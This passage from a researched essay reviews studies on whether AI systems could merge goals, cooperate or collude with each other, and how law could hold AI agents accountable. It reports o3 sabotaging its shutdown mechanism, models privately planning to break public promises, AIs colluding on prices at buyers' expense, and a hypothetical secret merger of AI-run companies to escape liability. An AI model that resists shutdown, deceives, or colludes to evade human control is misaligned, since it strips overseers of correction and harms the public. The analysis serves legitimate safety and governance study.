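| Weight of the first misaligned adapter | Harmless partner, Qwen | Harmless partner, Llama | Misaligned partner, Qwen | Misaligned partner, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 77% | 89% | 92% |
| 75% | 51% | 30% | 84% | 86% |
| 60% | 10% | 5% | 96% | 83% |
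| 50% | 1% | 1% | 95% | 92% |

A trait that both adapters had remained nearly intact after merging. A trait that only one had almost disappeared in an equal mix, and mostly disappeared even when that adapter had 60% of the weight. If AIs' goals behaved like the unshared trait, each of two merging AIs would need far more than half the weight to keep much of what it wanted, so they could not both succeed. If only one of them cared about humans, an equal merge might erase nearly all of that care, while an equally weighted sum of their goals would keep it at half its former weight.

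Merging removed less of the harmful behavior that the adapters had learned directly than of the broad misalignment. In Qwen, at a weight of 60%, the merged model kept 37% of the bad medical advice but only 10% of the harmful answers to other questions. Zhou and Rodolà warn that someone checking a merged model for general misalignment might find none and overlook the specific harm that remains. An AI inspecting a successor could make the same mistake.

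They also found that averaging two adapters did not match training one adapter on both tasks. One adapter had learned to classify a model's internal activity, and another to answer questions about the model's instructions. An adapter trained on both tasks together found a secret word hidden in another model 23.7% of the time, while no merge of the two separate adapters got above 12.6%. This result favors Dai's other suggestion, that two AIs could pool their data and computing power to train a new model, over merging the weights they already have.

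Unlike *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, *MAPES* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tests a merging method meant to preserve each side's values. Kim and Lee trained separate adapters for following instructions, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness, then merged them. About 71% of the weights they checked did not need to change in the same direction for all four values. Their method had a higher average score than the alternatives in all four small models they tested. In the larger Qwen model, it scored 49.0, compared with 46.4 for plain averaging.

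But most of the recovery after merging came from an ordinary round of further training on examples of better and worse answers. If two rival AIs merged this way, they would have to agree on the examples, so they would bargain over goals by bargaining over training data. Without this further training, each value may become weaker. In *Personality Vector* (2025), merging five personality traits at once made each one show less strongly, perhaps because the traits relied on overlapping weights.

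Barnett therefore seems right that current methods do not reliably turn two agents into one that pursues both sets of values. The results do less to answer Dai's question of why this should hold for future AIs, and the merged value models suggest that goals are easy to combine once they are in a separate network. None of these experiments tests whether AIs would choose to merge, because engineers picked the models and set the weights.

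### Programs that read each other

AIs that can't combine their goals may still be able to make deals they can trust. A prisoner's dilemma in which the players meet only once shows what such deals require.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

As before, both players have a reason to defect, so they end up with 1 each. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied what happens if each player instead submits a program that reads the other player's program before moving. One such program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

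If both players submit CliqueBot, both get 3. If A switches to any other program, B's CliqueBot detects the difference and defects, so A gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing only its own program, so the pair is a program equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) notes that two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium. Letting programs read each other's code therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

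CliqueBot is also fragile, since a single extra space in the other program makes it defect. The programs in *AI cooperation in practice*, which search for a proof that both sides will do the same thing, can cooperate despite such differences, but they can be hard to predict. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) gives examples of programs that seem likely to defect against each other but cooperate, and examples of the reverse.

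Real AIs will often know only part of how another AI works. Duclaux and colleagues simulated programs that received incomplete information about each other. The more the programs could learn about each other, the more cooperation an equilibrium could sustain, and the more cooperation emerged when successful programs spread through a population. These were simple programs, not language models, so the result shows what is possible in principle.

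In practice, programs used to gain very little from reading each other's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open tournament in 2013 in which programs received each other's code, and the top three ignored it and moved at random. Language models are much better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would keep cooperating with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time, and still 84% when random strings replaced all the names in the code.

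Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on Kimi K2 write programs to play each other, and revise them after seeing the opponent's last version. Agents told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. The programs examined each other's code most in the first round, and later relied more on how the opponent had played. When successful types of agent spread, a population of cooperative agents could last in the prisoner's dilemma, but so could a population of deceptive ones. In a more complex game about collecting coins, agents that cared only about their own score took over.

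Each match lasted ten moves, so agents could also punish a defection on the next move. This makes it hard to tell how much of the cooperation came from reading code.

Glass used strategies written in plain English instead of code. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally with the recipient or keeps them all. The dictator decides after reading the recipient's strategy, and every strategy plays both roles. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and worked out what the dictator's strategy required. Two other leading models gave the same answer in at least 96% of cases.

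Keeping everything was worth 4.11 points and getting half was worth 3.43, so a dictator who shared gave up only 0.68. A strategy therefore came out ahead if sharing with five others led one more to share with it. The winner, Mirror, shared only with those that would share with it, and scored 59.1. The strategy that always shared scored 48.1, and the one that never shared came last with 40.4.

One of the nine strategies, Chivalry, treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares, so it refuses to share with anyone that exploits the harmless. Humans would need AIs to do this. An AI that gains 0.68 by exploiting one harmless player loses 3.43 if a follower of Chivalry then stops sharing with it, so exploitation yields a net gain only if there are more than about five victims for each follower of Chivalry.

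In Glass's simulation of strong competition, Chivalry and the strategy that always shares both survived in about 20% of runs from random starting populations. In the rest, a rival strategy won and eliminated those who always share, whom it punishes because their sharing also helps the selfish. So a law among AIs that protects the harmless can be stable, but in this simulation it needed a favorable starting population.

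Humans might be worse off than the harmless players in this game, because those players are sometimes dictator and give something to the others, while humans with nothing to offer would always be recipients. The documents were also accurate, so no player could claim to use Mirror and then keep everything.

### Cooperation between AIs that think alike

Experimenters often try to get AIs to cooperate by changing the game. *CoopEval* (2026), for example, let agents play repeatedly, build reputations, use mediators or sign contracts. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues changed only what the players knew. They had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and told each model how similar its opponent was to it, from 0 to 100%.

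Without any mention of similarity, eight of the nine models defected nearly every time. GPT-4o, an older model, chose more or less at random. As the similarity score rose, six models switched to cooperating every time at some point between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 7 out of 10 tries, and never at 100%.

Many of the models treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice. Suppose the score is 70%, with the payoffs in the table above. If the other player always defects when it doesn't match the model's choice, cooperating is worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 and defecting is worth 1. If a mismatch means the other player makes the opposite choice, cooperating is still worth 2.1, but defecting is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2. So two models that use the same score can make different decisions because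 they assume different things about a mismatch.

The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff and rarely about the total for both players, so they could cooperate without sharing a goal, a contract or a court. This favors a future in which AIs stay separate but act together, though cooperation became much harder with more than two players. The result is a bad sign for humans, because an AI would have little reason to believe that a human makes decisions the way it does.

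This kind of trust would also be easy to abuse. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku responded even to scores that were random noise. When the models judged similarity for themselves by reading each other's reasoning, they consistently rated one another as very similar. An AI could exploit others by imitating the way they write.

### Promises, prices and penalties

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do what they announce. Three leading models played six games in groups, for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. The private plans show whether an agent that broke its word had planned to do so or had changed its mind.

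When a model broke an announcement, it had usually already planned to in private. This was true of more than 90% of broken announcements in the games with the most deception. Each model's honesty varied by game, and the same model could keep its word every time in one and break it almost every time in another.

The models also disagreed about whether an announcement was a binding commitment. Those that took announcements at face value would lose out to those that didn't, and gaps in payoffs between models appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. This supports the trading forecast in one respect, because AIs from different developers would have a use for contracts and courts, which settle in advance what counts as a promise and what happens to those who break one.

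Law also has to influence what agents do, and models don't always respond to incentives. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports how models played a game that researchers designed to study climate change. Members of a group pay into a common fund, and if the fund stays too small, they risk losing what they have left. In one test, the other players followed scripts that made every contribution a waste of money. The best response was to pay nothing, but every model paid something. Two kept paying even after the outcome was settled.

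Humans might welcome AIs that give from habit, since such AIs might keep paying rent even when they had no reason to. But the habit would offer little protection if competition favored AIs that gave less. The habit also weakens Assadi's argument, which assumes that AIs weigh the consequences of theft, because an AI that gives regardless of incentives may also ignore those consequences.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents choose between a group whose members could punish or reward each other and one where they could not. Some ordinary models reached and sustained high levels of cooperation. Models that reason at length before acting, such as OpenAI's o1, cooperated much less and tended to free-ride on others' contributions. If AIs are to police each other, as Assadi hopes, some of them must accept a loss to enforce the rules, and an AI that reasons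 well about its own interest may leave that to others.

Pricing experiments show agents keeping an unwritten deal to charge high prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. They learned to charge more than they would have under competition, although they could not communicate. If one cut its price, the others responded with a temporary price war and then gradually raised their prices again. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that language models also set high prices, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affect how high those prices are.

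The sellers in these markets remain separate. Each earns its own profit and would undercut the others if it could get away with it, but they act together against the buyers, much as AIs might keep the peace among themselves at humans' expense. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2020 result as a case in which each system does the job its owner gave it and the public is still worse off. The extra profit now goes to human owners, but it would go to AIs if they owned the companies.

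A market can also put humans at a disadvantage without collusion. Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), in which some AI agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. The shopping agents tended to accept the first offer, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better product. A human seller who took an hour to answer would lose nearly every sale, even if the law treated humans and AIs alike. This matters less to people who live off rental income than to people who still have something to sell.

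### Shared habits and shared goals

AIs that learn to keep prices high together, or to cooperate with AIs like themselves, do not necessarily share a goal, so this behaviour does not show that they are becoming one agent. Two taxi drivers may both learn to take the long way to the airport and still compete for passengers. To show that AIs had a common goal, an experiment would have to find them giving up some of their own success to help the others, or working towards one result even when their instructions conflicted. Similarly, the finding that models' utilities grow more alike does not by itself show a common goal. Two AIs that both rank their own survival first would give matching answers to a questionnaire, but each might be willing to sacrifice the other.

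## AI agents in use: how varied they are and what law applies to them

The best-known AI agents run on models from only a few developers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent general-purpose agents as of the end of 2025. Nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Apart from those three companies and some Chinese developers, agent makers generally write software around a model they rent. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose among several developers' models. The index leaves out agents that companies use only internally and agents that do one kind of work, such as coding, so the full population may be more varied.

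Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, is an extreme case. Only AI agents can post there, though humans can watch. More than a million agents registered within days, and some began drafting a constitution for themselves. In *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance*, the blogger elsiejang1 describes the agents as overwhelmingly copies of one Claude model running in the same software, but gives no count. If so, the agents' apparent agreement may have come from one model's habits repeated across many copies.

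Grace's argument that AIs would find it hard to conspire against humans assumes many independent parties. Three model families could provide them only if the families differ from each other, or if copies within a family act independently.

### How alike different models are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They focused on shared mistakes because two accurate models will agree on most questions simply by both being right.

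| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

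*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 (1 would mean the errors always rose and fell together). The paper suggests that the models may resemble each other because they learned from much of the same text, had similar training from human feedback, and share a basic design. Some answers may also have been in the training data.

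These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how often unrelated judges would agree. Suppose three quarters of the people who get a question wrong choose the same tempting answer, and the rest split evenly between two others. Two strangers who both get it wrong will then give the same answer about 59% of the time, almost as often as the models on HELM. The forecasting figures have a similar problem. Two forecasters who know nothing and always answer 50% have perfectly correlated errors, because the outcome alone determines their errors. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the general point that conclusions about excessive agreement can change drastically with the baseline and the set of models compared.

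Models share many errors, but nobody has established how many more they share than independent judges would. Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. Even with 20 firms using models picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. But some of the applicants without interviews were probably weak candidates whom any competent recruiter would have turned down.

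Filan estimated a 39% chance that at least one of 100 AIs would start robbing humans, assuming that each has a 0.5% chance of doing so and acts independently. If all 100 always made the same mistakes, the chance would fall to 0.5%, but they would all rob at once and no AI would be left to punish them.

### Whether copies act as one

Barnett gives two reasons why copies of a model need not act as one agent. The first is that developers and their customers train models after the initial training, so the deployed versions differ. One of his critics replied that the best model is a natural monopoly, because it costs billions of dollars to make and customers have little reason to license any other. In that case, customers would use either that model or smaller ones trained to imitate it.

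But copies can differ without further training. Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of Claude, one instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. They might both be content with any flight, or they might compete hard for the booking. This partly supports Barnett, but the copies disagree about only one trip and may have nothing left to disagree about once someone has booked it. Lasting conflict would require goals that extend beyond a single task.

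Barnett's second reason is that an AI may have preferences about itself, which philosophers call indexical. For example, two copies of an AI might each want to own the most paperclips. An AI might also want to be the one that helps its user, and not care whether a copy does.

Against this, Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior. In its first tests, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the instructions told it to allow "the machine" rather than "yourself" to be shut down. Models that already resisted did so more often when the instructions added that the model was the only copy and would never run again. Arbel and colleagues conclude that at least some models care about their copies as they care about themselves.

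The experiments are weak evidence that copies would act as one agent. A model may have responded to the dramatic wording without caring about any copy. Even a model that wants some copy of itself to survive might compete with the other copies for money. A better test would let a copy sacrifice its own success to help another copy succeed.

Owners can also keep copies apart. One of Barnett's readers, an engineer, suggested blocking messages between AIs and using chips that run only weights with a valid digital signature. Such chips would also stop AIs from merging by rewriting their own goals, because the new weights would have no signature. Both measures require humans to keep control of the chips.

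### What an AI agent can do in law

No major legal system lets an AI own property, make a contract or sue in its own name. AI agents can buy and sell things because the law treats their actions as those of a person or company. In the United States, under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract formed by software can be valid if the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract binds. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no human has looked at the terms. When one company's purchasing agent makes a deal with another company's sales agent, the two companies are the parties.

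In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that an AI cannot be the author of a copyrighted work. It reasoned in part that copyright initially belongs to the author and that a machine cannot own property.

People and companies are also liable for what their AIs do. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A European Union directive treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker can be liable for defects. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

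At least three American states have barred legal personhood for AI: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law also bars it for land, bodies of water, plants and nonhuman animals. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most autonomous robots might one day become "electronic persons", but in 2020 it said that AI systems have no legal personality.

These bans don't necessarily stop an AI from running a company. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, as Arbel and colleagues note, but Wyoming and Tennessee recognize organizations that software can govern. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that ordinary company law already lets software control a legal entity in practice. If he is right, an AI could decide what happens to a mine without owning it, because the company would own it. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki wants to ban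 such companies because he expects criminals to be their main users.

Present law therefore offers little support for Assadi's argument that AIs would protect human property to protect their own. AIs have no property to lose, and the bans on personhood draw the kind of clear line between humans and AIs that worried Grace.

### Identifying the AI that acted

Holding owners liable works only if a victim can find them, which is not always easy. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied, 21 had no documented practice of telling people they were dealing with an AI. Six present themselves to websites as ordinary browsers. Only one, ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests so websites can confirm where they came from.

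Arbel and colleagues call tracing an AI agent's action to a human "thin" identification. They think it will not be enough, because owners cannot foresee or supervise everything their agents do. A store can hire carefully and still employ someone who attacks a customer, so the law punishes the attacker as well as, or instead of, the store. To punish an AI in the same way, a court would have to know where one AI ends and another begins. Arbel and colleagues call this "thick" identification.

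They explain the difficulty using twins named Anna and Betty. Suppose people always blame Anna for what either twin does. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. Now suppose each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants. Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and hand Betty her savings before a court can take them. The law has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, even though they look the same from outside. AIs are harder still, because they can copy themselves, split up, merge and disappear.

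Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation (A-corp). A human would register it and be publicly identified as its owner, and AIs would run it. It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The owner would give an AI manager a private key, a secret code for signing decisions, and only signed decisions would count as the company's. The manager could pass on limited powers, for example by letting one copy inspect a network and another spend up to $100. A bank or seller could check each signature against a public registry in a fraction of a second. Eventually, the law would require agents that deal with the public to belong to an A-corp, and businesses to check that they do.

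A court would not need to know how many AIs were inside an A-corp. AIs need money and computing power for almost any goal, and the A-corp would own both. A manager that gave full control to an AI with different goals could lose everything, so it would share control only with AIs whose goals matched its own. Some managers would make mistakes, and their A-corps would waste their assets on internal fights and go bankrupt. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents that respond to fines.

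An A-corp's property would be less secure than the property Assadi wants AIs to have, because the human owner could take out all the profits and close the company. Arbel and colleagues think a successful company would be worth keeping, so its owner might instead let the AIs spend some of the money on their own goals, much as an employer pays a salary.

### When two A-corps merge

Arbel and colleagues do not discuss what would happen if the AIs running two A-corps merged. If they merged openly, the rule for ordinary corporations could apply. The surviving corporation takes over the property and debts of both, so anyone whom either had harmed can still sue. The A-corps' owners would approve the merger, and the registry would cancel the old keys and issue new ones.

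A legal system meant to govern many separate AIs could also make it easier for them to merge into one. The registry would make such a merger safer for the AIs, because neither could gain much by secretly keeping a copy of itself running. The copy would have no key and no legal claim to assets, and sellers of computing power would have good reason to refuse its business.

A secret merger is harder to deal with. Suppose one A-corp has $10 million and another has $100,000, and their managers adopt the same combined goal without telling anyone. They have a plan that would earn $1 million and do $5 million of damage to a town. If the rich company carries it out, a court can make it pay for the damage, so the plan loses money. If the poor company carries it out and passes the earnings to the rich one through an ordinary-looking contract, the town may recover only $100,000, in which case the merged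 agent gains $900,000.

Courts can sometimes look past a company's separate status, such as when it has far too little money for the risks it takes or exists to hide a fraud. But these two companies might have different owners who know nothing about the plan. To hold the rich company liable, the town might have to show that both managers share a goal, which the A-corp was supposed to make unnecessary. The incentives that Arbel and colleagues describe encourage AIs within one company to have the same goal, but don't ensure that AIs in different companies have different goals. Arbel and colleagues argue that the cost of registration would discourage an AI from spreading itself across many A-corps, but AIs that merge already have two.

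The proposal would therefore work if agents merged openly, but probably not if they merged in secret. A registry might list 1,000 companies when a single agent ran 600 of them. The possibility of secret mergers also weakens the proposers' hope that law-abiding A-corps would unite against any that turned on humans.

Fines and confiscation also work only on AIs that depend on others for what they need. Today's agents run on computers that people own and can switch off. An AI that controlled its own power plants and chip factories, and could defend them, would lose little if a registry removed it. We cannot infer how such an AI would respond to the law from how today's agents respond.

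### Separate markets and shared law

Even if AIs stay separate and obey laws, they might trade mainly with each other under their own rules. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes markets in which AI agents deal with one another, and uses "permeability" for how much such a market and the human economy can affect each other. In a sealed market, agents might pay each other in a currency that buys nothing outside. If a market arises without a plan and is fully permeable, the agents are taking part in the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues think the world is heading towards a large, unplanned agent economy that is probably highly permeable.

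Permeability affects whether humans and AIs share one law. Suppose a farmer's agent pays another agent 1,000 credits for soil data, and the seller delivers made-up numbers. If credits buy only computing time inside the market, the market's operator can refund them and expel the seller. No human court has to be involved, and the operator's rules need not mention humans. But if people can exchange credits for dollars, the farmer has lost real money and can sue. The court then has to decide what an AI seller owes its customers, and the owner of an A-corp that another AI cheated could later rely on that decision.

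Sealing the market could, however, protect people from some financial crashes. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and researchers blame automated trading for at least part of the fall. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a similar crash among AI agents could spread to the human economy if the market is permeable enough, so they see a case for separate currencies and other barriers. But these barriers would also give AIs a reason to build their own courts and property records. AIs would then have less reason to fear that robbing humans would set a precedent that threatened their own property.

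A permeable market would not guarantee humans a good deal either. Tomašev and colleagues cite early studies in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better terms for their users. If assistants bargain thousands of times a day, people with weaker assistants could lose a little each time without anyone breaking the law.

For now, little separates AI agents from the systems people use. Many agents browse the same websites and use the same accounts as their users, and only 6 of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied support a leading protocol for communicating with other agents. Amazon objected that the AI company Perplexity's browser agent did not identify itself, and threatened Perplexity with ordinary legal action.

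Today's agents are subject to human law because they act for people and companies and have no money or courts of their own. AIs able to set up their own institutions might not keep using human ones. Tomašev and colleagues point out that no single party controls how permeable a market is, because it depends on many participants' choices. If AIs come to make most of those choices, humans may have little say in whether the human and AI economies stay under the same law.
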